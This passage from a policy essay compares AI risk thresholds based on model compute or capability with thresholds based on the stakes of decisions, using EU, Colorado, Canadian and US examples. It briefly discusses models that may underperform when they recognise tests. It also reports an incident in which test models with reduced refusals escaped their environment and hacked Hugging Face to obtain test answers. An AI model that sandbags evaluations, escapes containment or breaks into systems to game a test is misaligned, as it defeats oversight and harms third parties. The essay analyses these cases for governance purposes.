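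Röttger and colleagues propose counting a model's users directly. Every month, each company that gives access to a model would report how many registered users sent it more than a minimum number of requests. Where users don't have to register, the company would count internet addresses. If a customer connects its own app to the model, the app's operator would report its users separately, because there might be a million of them. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect that only companies with thousands of users would need to report, probably a few hundred companies, and suggest treating reach as a factor in systemic risk once a model has millions of users.

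They reject surveys and public signs of popularity such as downloads. People generally know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is answering them, and the Act's duties attach to the model. Companies mostly have these figures already.

Reach would measure how many people are exposed to a model, a part of the scale of consequence that a capability test leaves out. But the definition counts only people who interact with the model themselves. If 300 recruiters operate the hiring tool from the first section, it adds 300 people to the model's reach, even though it scored 200,000 applicants a year. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who only receive automated decisions because counting everyone who comes across a model's output would put nearly every internet user within reach of the major models. The exclusion is a sensible way to keep the count meaningful, but it leaves out the people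 whom decision-level thresholds exist to protect.

It is also uncertain whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Recital 111, as the European Commission reproduces it, treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues think the text gives enough support for using reach as one criterion among several.

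The duties suit risks that come from a model's capability better than risks that come from its reach. Protecting a model from theft, for example, does nothing about bias in the answers it gives to millions of people. When Röttger and colleagues wrote, the latest draft of the code of practice, which explains how providers can comply, singled out four types of systemic risk, all linked to advanced capabilities. Röttger and colleagues do think the general duties to assess and reduce risk could cover bias. A reach threshold would also be hard to plan for, since a model's reach changes every month.

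### Developers' own capability thresholds

The leading AI companies set capability thresholds for themselves. Unlike the EU's general standard, each threshold concerns a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the company commits to certain safeguards once a model could contribute to that danger.

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model at the level below, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In August, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls,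 while it could not yet rule out that the model was Critical. It released Astra in September but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it judged to have reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It then needs safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do much greater damage, and Anthropic's judgment meant it did not have to treat Opus 5.5 as a serious source of help with those.

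These thresholds follow the severity of harm more closely than compute or a general capability score do. Unlike the EU's relative definition, they don't depend on how many better models exist. But each company wrote its own thresholds and decided whether its model had crossed them, and neither company's policy required a regulator to agree.

### How far to trust the tests

Benchmarks quickly stop being useful measures of capability. When Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed using HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, they already suspected that HumanEval was saturated and MMLU-Pro nearly so. SWE-bench Verified remained useful only a little longer. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some models' training data also included problems from the benchmark.

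Hobbhahn and colleagues want to replace saturated benchmarks and revise the cut-off every six months. This should work for a relative threshold, which only has to separate the best models from the rest. It is harder to do for a threshold tied to a danger. If every new model scores high enough on the available tests to suggest it could help with a biological weapon, developers can no longer use those tests to show that a model is safe. They then have to build a harder test or assume that the model has the capability.

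Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a capability. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 to reason at length before answering, came third from last in the JRC trial with a score of −2.66. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept reaching its token limit before answering. Anyone who relied on that score would have cleared one of the stronger models in the table because of the token limit.

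Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a detailed protocol as a remedy. A provider would use the same instructions and settings for every model and average several runs on most of the question-and-answer benchmarks. For agent tasks, it would give the model a few basic tools. If the regulator used the provider's stated methods and got a much better result, the regulator's result would count. The protocol makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't require the best possible set-up, because its purpose is only to identify which models are ahead. A person who wants to use a model for an attack can spend months improving the instructions and tools, so a low result in a standard test is weak evidence of what that person could achieve.

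A developer might also lower a model's test score to stay below a threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. They add that a low score would hurt the developer's reputation, since companies use the same benchmarks to advertise their models. This argument is persuasive for mathematics and programming, but much less so for biological weapons, where a low score would not put off ordinary customers.

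None of these measures deals with a model that does worse of its own accord when it recognises a test. Needham, Hobbhahn and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell records of tests from records of ordinary use, although not as well as people could. This doesn't show that models deliberately fail tests, but it weakens the assumption that a model will behave in use as it did when tested. Public benchmarks are especially easy to recognise. Keeping test questions secret, which Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for other reasons, would help somewhat.

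The usual way to keep developers from grading themselves is to bring in outsiders. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners test the models of the largest developers. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets federal standards, so that a developer could not pass by setting itself an easy threshold. Accredited private evaluators might later take over part of the work. At first the developer would choose its evaluator. In the final phase the government would assign a second one, presumably because evaluators who depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient.

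ARI acknowledges that no healthy market for such evaluators exists. It also starts with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, combined with $100 million in annual training costs, and would have the regulator adopt a capability-based definition only "in time". Outside testers would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but they would face the same problems with saturated benchmarks and models that behave differently when tested. They would also need enough access and time to try as hard as an attacker would.

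### Holds on release in the United States

In the summary of the same plan, published in August 2026, ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI doesn't name a model, an agency or a legal power there, and without a document or an example the claim remains unverified. It might refer to formal orders, or to companies that agreed to wait after private talks with officials. The claim also supports ARI's campaign for a law with published standards. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra don't confirm it, because the company attributed them to its own framework.

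If it is accurate, the United States has had a form of official designation without the criteria in Annex XIII or the right to a reassessment under Article 52. Under an unpublished practice, a developer cannot know in advance what will stop a release, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat its competitors the same way. ARI would replace the practice with an emergency power that Congress defines. An order to halt a release would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

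## Thresholds set by the stakes of a decision

A decision-level threshold applies however simple the software is, unlike the thresholds described so far, which all depend on the model. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers technology that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other output to help somebody make a decision about a person. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) points out that the bill does not use the term "artificial intelligence". Canada's rules for federal departments can apply to software that only follows rules officials wrote, as long as it replaces or assists somebody's judgment.

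Legislators have three ways to specify which decisions a law covers. They can list areas of life, describe how seriously a decision must affect the person, or score each system and attach heavier duties to higher scores. Colorado's law combines the first two methods.

### Lists of areas and uses

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. A system is high-risk under the Annex only if its intended purpose matches a specific use listed within one of these areas. The employment uses include filtering job applications and deciding on promotions and dismissals. Those in essential services include judging eligibility for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency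 calls.

The EU postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards, which providers need, and to delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

Colorado lists seven domains: education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Its list differs from the EU's Annex III on some common decisions. Colorado includes a private landlord's choice of tenants, while Annex III has no entry for it, although a credit score used to make the choice would count. Colorado also includes car insurance pricing, which Annex III omits. Police and border decisions are prominent in Annex III but fall under none of Colorado's domains.

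A list lets a software firm check whether its product is covered before selling it, but whoever writes the list has to think of every important decision in advance. The EU's high-risk rules may miss some decisions on public permits and licences, for example. The preamble to the EU's 2026 regulation mentions tools that score these applications as AI systems outside the high-risk category whose biases can still restrict people's rights. In response, the EU let the providers and deployers of such systems process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but it did not extend the high-risk duties to them.

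Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Before adding a use, it must consider how many people the use could harm, how intense the harm could be and how reversible the outcome would be. These are most of the components of the scale of consequence. They affect which uses are listed, but have little effect on how a particular product is then classified.

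### Tests of the effect on a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It does not list the domains this covers. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit the person is entitled to. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

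Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision may have a significant effect if it substantially affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if its impact is prolonged or permanent, or, at the extreme, if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Canada's score also takes duration into account. A permit refusal that fell outside Annex III could still meet the European test if a machine made the decision alone.

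The weakness of such a test is that the firm has to judge the effect, which varies from person to person. Being refused €500 of credit is a nuisance to someone with savings, but someone who needs the money to repair the car they drive to work could lose their job.

Colorado's original AI law of 2024 borrowed the GDPR's wording, and companies often had to consult European guidance to interpret it, according to Mondaq. The 2026 law drops that wording. A decision about a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for something in a listed domain now counts regardless of how serious its effect is. Decisions about prices and other terms that differ between people count only if they are reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access, or otherwise fundamentally alter it.

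Suppose a lender's software offers most borrowers a one-year loan of $10,000 at 9% interest. If it charges one borrower 10%, that person pays about $100 more, which would rarely keep anyone from borrowing. If it charges 35%, the borrower pays about $2,600 more, and the offer may amount to a refusal. The difference becomes material somewhere between these rates, but the law gives no figure.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, binds only US federal agencies. It defines "high-impact AI" as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or access to things such as housing, credit and government services. The definition therefore covers more than decisions about individuals. For example,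 a system that controls part of a power grid can be high-impact even if it doesn't assess anybody.

### Canada's scored levels

Canada grades systems instead of dividing them into high-risk and other. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers about 97 institutions and lists a tool that screens CVs for interviews among the covered systems.

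The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that a department must complete and publish before using such a system. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points that a system scores determines its impact level. Up to 25% is level I, 26–50% is level II, 51–75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

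The table shows how an invented assessment changes as a department uses its software for more serious decisions about people with disabilities. The software first approves changes to the date of a benefit payment, then grants for equipment. Later it recommends whether to stop the benefit, and finally whether to fund urgent treatment. The maximum scores are real, but the other scores are invented.

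| Area (maximum points) | Payment date | Equipment grant | Stopping the benefit | Urgent treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project (22) | 5 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| System (17) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Algorithm (15) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision (8) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Impact (52) | 6 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| Data (55) | 18 | 28 | 31 | 41 |
| Total (169) | 38 | 68 | 92 | 133 |
| Percentage | 22% | 40% | 54% | 79% |
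| Impact level | I | II | III | IV |
| Typical effects at this level | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Must a human make the final decision? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 20 questions on impact cover how long the effects of a decision last and whether they can be reversed. If the software wrongly refuses a new payment date, the claimant can ask again next month. A wrongly stopped benefit may be restored too late to undo the harm, and a mistake about urgent treatment may be fatal.

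The 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision from level III upward. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept that threshold. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The summary in its *Progress on AI in government* mentions more transparency, better testing and more accountability for senior officials, but doesn't mention a change to the level at which a human must decide.

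Other duties increase with the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one outside expert at levels II and III and at least two at level IV. Under the 2023 version, the department's most senior official had to approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, had to approve one at level IV.

Besides the risk questions, the questionnaire has 41 questions about mitigation, on topics such as consultation, data quality, privacy and ways to appeal. A department that earns at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The system that recommends stopping a benefit would fall from 92 points to about 78, or 46% of the maximum. That would put it at level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Good data and an audit trail can make a wrong decision less likely, but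 they do not make its effects easier to reverse.

The score also includes much that has little to do with consequences for people. The decision and impact areas are together worth 60 points, or 36% of the total, so they could not lift a system above level II on their own. The data area, which covers matters such as personal information and security classification, is worth slightly more than the impact area. This weighting makes sense for deciding how much care a project needs, but it weakens the score as a measure of how badly a decision could hurt someone.

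Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the correct one. A department that hasn't worked out whether its mistakes are reversible would therefore score lower than one that has established that they are irreversible. It must repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, which gives it a chance to find out.

### Notice and appeal in Colorado

Colorado's duties are lighter. In the case of the job applicant whom the hiring tool ranked 214th, the employer would have to tell applicants about the tool before using it, and a prominent notice on its recruitment page would be enough. If it rejected the applicant, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language and to say how to get more information, including the tool's name and the kinds of personal data it used.

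The applicant can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate data, such as a wrong employment date. But the employer does not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant cannot use this right to challenge the ranking itself. The law provides a human review for that purpose. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output.

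The employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If it turns away 200,000 applicants a year and 5% of them ask for a review, the 10,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, which is more than one person's working year. A large employer might argue that this is unreasonable, and if that argument succeeded, the right would be weakest where the tool affected the most people. A bakery with six applicants could hardly make that argument, and it has to comply too, because the 2026 law has no exemption for small businesses.

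The 2024 act would have required much more. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects groups such as women or older people. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) lists the other duties as risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and public statements about the use of AI. The 2026 law drops all these duties. It also removes legal services from the list of domains and ends a protection for companies that followed recognised risk management standards.

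Discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and the annual assessments under the old law would have given companies a reason to look for it. Under the new law, companies have to consider adverse outcomes one decision at a time. Applicants who receive a good explanation of their own rejection still won't know whether the tool rejects people like them more often. They can sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and a court would divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, but they first need a reason to suspect a pattern.

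The 2024 act never took effect. Legislators had already delayed it when xAI challenged it in federal court on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that designing a model is protected speech. The US Department of Justice moved on 24 April to join the case against the state. Three days later, the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. According to National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot now that the duties on discrimination are gone. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, thinks the state should have narrowed the law further.

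The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the explanations and human review, and was working on them in July. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is very little for a law that covers employers, landlords and lenders across a state.

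### From human oversight to a human decision

The GDPR also provides for human review on request. A company can make a significant decision entirely by machine if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Unlike Colorado's law, the GDPR does not limit human review to what is commercially reasonable.

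The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems before anyone complains. Providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people should understand the system's limits, be aware that they may rely on it too much, and be able to override or stop it. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or assist decisions about them. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

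Oversight does not require a human to make every decision. A recruiter could check a sample of the hiring tool's rankings and stop the tool if something went wrong, without reading the CV of the applicant ranked 214th. The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision for remote biometric identification. Two people must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

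M-25-21 requires similar oversight. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and give people affected by them a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices for each system or stop using it, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

Canada goes further at levels III and IV by requiring an official to make the final decision. But an official who agrees with the software every time adds little protection. The 2024 draft amendments included a duty to record how often people override a system, which would at least show whether they ever disagree with it.

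### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the most consequential one that governments have promised to leave to humans. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision.

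These commitments set a decision-level threshold that covers a single decision. They apply regardless of a model's training compute or test performance, and for good reason. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The computers behind it had a tiny fraction of the power of those that train today's models, and no model-level threshold in current law would have covered them.

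Petrov's job was to inform the decision, which someone else would have made. The American, British and French commitments also cover the work of informing the decision. The statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision, so it would arguably allow a machine to assess an attack and present its conclusion to a leader who has a few minutes to respond. None of the commitments is a treaty or provides for inspections.

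Ordinary AI law would not fill the gap, because the AI Act excludes military systems, M-25-21 excludes national security systems, and Canada's Directive does not apply to the Canadian Armed Forces.

### What the thresholds leave out

Most decision-level thresholds depend on how a decision affects one person, not on how many people the system makes decisions about. Canada's tool suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients, but it does not list the number of clients as an impact. Under the AI Act, public bodies and some private deployers must describe which groups their system is likely to affect and how often they will use it. By then the system is already classed as high-risk, so this information can affect the precautions they take but not whether the heavy duties apply.

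Counting one decision at a time also misses the effect of many organisations using the same software. Suppose two employers use separate hiring tools, each of which wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, a good applicant has a 0.04% chance of being wrongly rejected by both, or one in 2,500. If both employers use the same tool and it repeats its mistakes, the chance is 2%, or one in 50. With 20 employers, an applicant facing separate tools would almost certainly get past some of them. A shared tool could reject the same person for all 20 jobs, even though each employer would have made and explained only one ordinary rejection.

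The other large omission is harm that reaches people without any decision about them. Colorado's law excludes advertising, search and content moderation from its definition of a consequential decision, and Canada's Directive does not cover policy decisions, even though such decisions can affect everyone in the country. Annex III is broader, since it includes safety systems for infrastructure and tools meant to influence elections. But it does not cover people who use a general model to carry out an attack, and neither do the proxies Newsom preferred.

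The EU faced a version of this problem with apps that turn ordinary photographs into realistic sexual images. Such an app makes no decision about the person in the photograph, who may not know the app exists. The EU used its 2026 regulation to ban systems intended to create such images without consent, rather than adding the apps to Annex III. The ban applies from December 2026 and also covers other systems that foreseeably produce these images, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

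## Which kind of threshold follows the scale of consequence

Apps that produce fake sexual images stayed outside the EU's list of high-risk uses without their makers having to disguise anything. A threshold can fail in this way even if every developer reports its compute honestly and every company describes its software accurately. If everyone complies honestly, how well a threshold works depends on how closely its proxy, either the model's capability or the kind of decision, tracks how many people are affected and how badly.

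### The argument for a line on the model

The case for acting on the model depends on three claims:

1. A system's capability limits the worst it can do.
2. Developers can measure capability before release.
3. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

If they are all true, a regulator should act before release, while the danger is measurable and one company still controls the model.

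Capability plausibly limits the worst case for attacks. A model that cannot write working software cannot write a new computer virus, whoever asks for one. But a system can also do harm because somebody gave it authority. If a government connects a simple formula to its payment system, the formula can stop a million pensions despite its lack of capability. A defender of model-level thresholds can reply that whoever grants authority can also take it back, so the government can disconnect the formula and pay the pensions. This reply is good, but it narrows the claim that capability limits the worst case to harms that take skill, such as attacks, or harms from models that act against their developer's wishes.

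Measurement before release is harder to defend. Besides the problems with benchmarks, a test result describes the model as it was that week, and users will later add tools and better instructions. Heim answers in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the first filter doesn't need to be precise. Evaluations tend to be imprecise and to cover one domain, whereas a very large training run shows that a great deal of work went into a model. In his view, this justifies more caution, especially about dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. This is a sound reason to look closely at large models, but accepting it means conceding part of the claim, because before release the developer reliably knows only the compute and must partly guess at capability.

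A critic can say that even if listing every use is impossible, the law doesn't need a list, because fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses a language model or a telephone. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that enforcing such laws should remain the main way to police illegal conduct. But he imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have 10,000 cases to investigate, while the developer might have little or no duty to prevent more.

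The example works only if the developer can do something about the fraud. Ball acknowledges that developers of open models, which anyone can download, often cannot monitor how people use them, and that users can frequently remove the safeguards with very little compute. For those models, the developer's last real chance to act is before release. Ball prefers to regulate frontier companies rather than individual models, because models change too often, but his fraud example supports regulating developers under either approach.

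### The argument for a line on the decision

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Harm comes through what somebody uses a system to do.
2. The kind of decision shows how much is at stake.
3. An identifiable person or organisation controls the use.

A model can cause harm only when someone runs it, and it need not be advanced to do so. Toner and Fist observed that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not arise mainly from the most advanced systems, so a law covering only those systems would neglect these problems.

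A model that does damage while its developer is still testing it is a counterexample to decision-level thresholds. The law could count testing as a use and add tests of cyberattack skills to its list of high-risk uses, but it would still need a model-level threshold to specify how capable a model must be before its tests count, because the same test is harmless with a weak model and dangerous with a strong one.

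The claim about stakes is true but incomplete. A wrongly refused mortgage matters more than a wrongly refused discount, but the kind of decision doesn't reveal how often the software is wrong or how many people it assesses, and some important decisions look minor. The best answer to these objections is that the deployer can find all this out. A bank knows how many applications it receives and can check a sample for mistakes, while the developer of the underlying model knows neither figure. Existing laws make little use of the deployer's knowledge, but legislators could add the number of people assessed to the threshold.

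Control is easy to establish for institutions, because a hospital or a bank has an address, a budget and somebody who signed the contract for the software. Heim himself relies on this when he discusses a legal adviser built on a frontier model, whose harms he thinks "should be regulated at the use level". Control is not easy to establish for a criminal, who will not register as a deployer, or for an agent that leaves the environment in which somebody was supposed to control it.

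Ball also objects that requiring companies to assess risks before using AI can spread paperwork through the whole economy, on top of existing laws, without settling what responsible use looks like. He would prefer regulators to write measurable standards for each industry. His objection is mainly to the duties, but it also matters when a rule covers something harmless by mistake. If a compute threshold includes a harmless model, the burden usually falls on one rich company, while a domain list that includes a harmless kind of software may burden thousands of small ones.

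### A health-care score that took almost no computation

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the organisations use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* gives a figure of over 70 million people for this algorithm alone.

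The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. At the hospital in the study, it automatically picked out patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile, but not those below it.

Obermeyer and his colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. The software predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had poorer access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill.

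The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who would get extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A compute threshold would miss this software. The paper doesn't report the training compute, but as a rough comparison, fitting an ordinary regression with 150 variables to ten million patient records takes roughly 10^7 × 150^2 operations, or about 2 × 10^11. The EU's threshold is more than 40 trillion times higher. A capability test wouldn't have helped much either, because cost looked like an effective stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. A more powerful model trained to predict the same costs could have repeated the mistake.

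A list of domains does better. From 2027, Colorado's law would seem to cover a score like this one. But explaining one patient's score at a time would probably not have exposed the bias, since the researchers needed tens of thousands of records to find it.

The study is also a limited measure of consequence, because it shows whom the software passed over but not how many of them became sicker as a result. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. Obermeyer and his colleagues considered the algorithm typical of the industry and expected the same mechanism to operate in other sectors. The mechanism probably recurs wherever developers use cost as a stand-in for need, but the gap could be much smaller or larger than 26%.

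### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such requests. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

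The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers when it disclosed it. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, no customer data was stolen. OpenAI later added that the models had used four accounts on four other online services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

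A list of consequential decisions would not have covered the test, because nobody was deciding anything about a person. Both models presumably took far more than 10^25 operations to train, which would put them over the EU's compute threshold, but the EU's duties depend on more than compute. Küsters explains in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on it. He concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

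That conclusion is most convincing for the prototype. Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. It is unclear whether those duties cover an internal test of a released model. Another case has not clarified this, since TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says nobody has explained which obligation that report was meant to fulfil. The code of practice that OpenAI signed gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach, but TNW found no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence.

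The incident suggests that measuring capability before release may not be early enough, since here the measurement itself led to the harm. The duties could begin with training instead of release, which would fix this without changing the proxy. President Biden's order required developers to report their plans for large training runs, so it could have applied to a prototype that never reached the market. It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI already knew that its models might be good at attacking computers and was testing them for that reason.

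### Routine letters and job applications

Compute thresholds can seem too strict for some ordinary uses and too lax for others. If a city council uses a frontier model trained with far more than 10^25 operations to write letters confirming appointments, the worst likely mistake is a wrong date. An employer might rank job applicants with a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but a mistake can keep someone from being hired.

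Judged by use, a domain list classifies both cases correctly, while the compute threshold wrongly covers the letters and leaves out the job applications. But the compute threshold places duties on the developer because somebody else could use the same model for an attack, and the council's harmless letters don't make that less likely.

Replacing the employer's model with one trained using 10^26 operations wouldn't help the applicants much. The developer would have to assess risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which have little to do with whether the ranking is fair. The system would no longer count as a miss, because it would be above the threshold, but an applicant could be as badly off as before.

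### Eight invented systems

The eight examples below show how much depends on the definition of consequence. The systems and their figures are invented. Expected harm is the number of people affected in a year, multiplied by the error rate and the average harm per error. Measuring harm in dollars is crude, but it lets us add up the results. The hospital score, for example, affects 5 million people a year and is wrong about 2% of them, or 100,000 people. At $2,000 per error, the expected harm is $200 million.

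| Invented system | Training compute (FLOP) | People affected per year | Error rate | Harm per error | Expected harm per year | Above 10^25? | In a listed domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | 10^12 | 5 million | 2% | $2,000 | $200 million | No | Yes |
| Job applicant ranking | 3 × 10^24 | 2 million | 2% | $1,500 | $60 million | No | Yes |
| Benefit eligibility checker | 10^15 | 400,000 | 3% | $4,000 | $48 million | No | Yes |
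| Video feed for teenagers | 10^21 | 30 million | 0.1% | $1,000 | $30 million | No | No |
| General advice chatbot | 4 × 10^26 | 50 million | 0.5% | $100 | $25 million | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | 2 × 10^26 | 200,000 | 1% | $500 | $1 million | Yes | No |
| Letter-drafting assistant | 10^26 | 3 million | 1% | $10 | $300,000 | Yes | No |
| Evening-class admissions tool | 10^19 | 2,000 | 5% | $200 | $20,000 | No | Yes |

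Suppose a system has high consequences if its expected harm is at least $20 million a year. Five of the eight systems qualify. The compute line includes only one of these five, the chatbot, and misses the other four. It also has two false alarms, the coding agent and the letter-drafting assistant. The domain list misses the video feed and the chatbot and has one false alarm, the evening-class tool. Systems above the compute line account for about 7% of total expected harm, and those on the domain list account for about 85%.

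Different figures would change this result, even without a catastrophe. If each of the chatbot's mistakes did $2,000 of harm instead of $100, the compute threshold would cover about 60% of the total harm. A small average harm adds up when 50 million people use a system, which is part of the case for counting how many people a system reaches.

Now suppose the coding agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping somebody carry out an attack that does $500 billion of damage. This adds $50 million to its expected annual harm.

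| Yearly chance of the attack | Coding agent's expected harm | Its rank among the eight | Share of harm above the compute line | Share of harm on the domain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 6th | 7% | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $6 million | 6th | 8% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $51 million | 3rd | 18% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $501 million | 1st | 61% | 36% |

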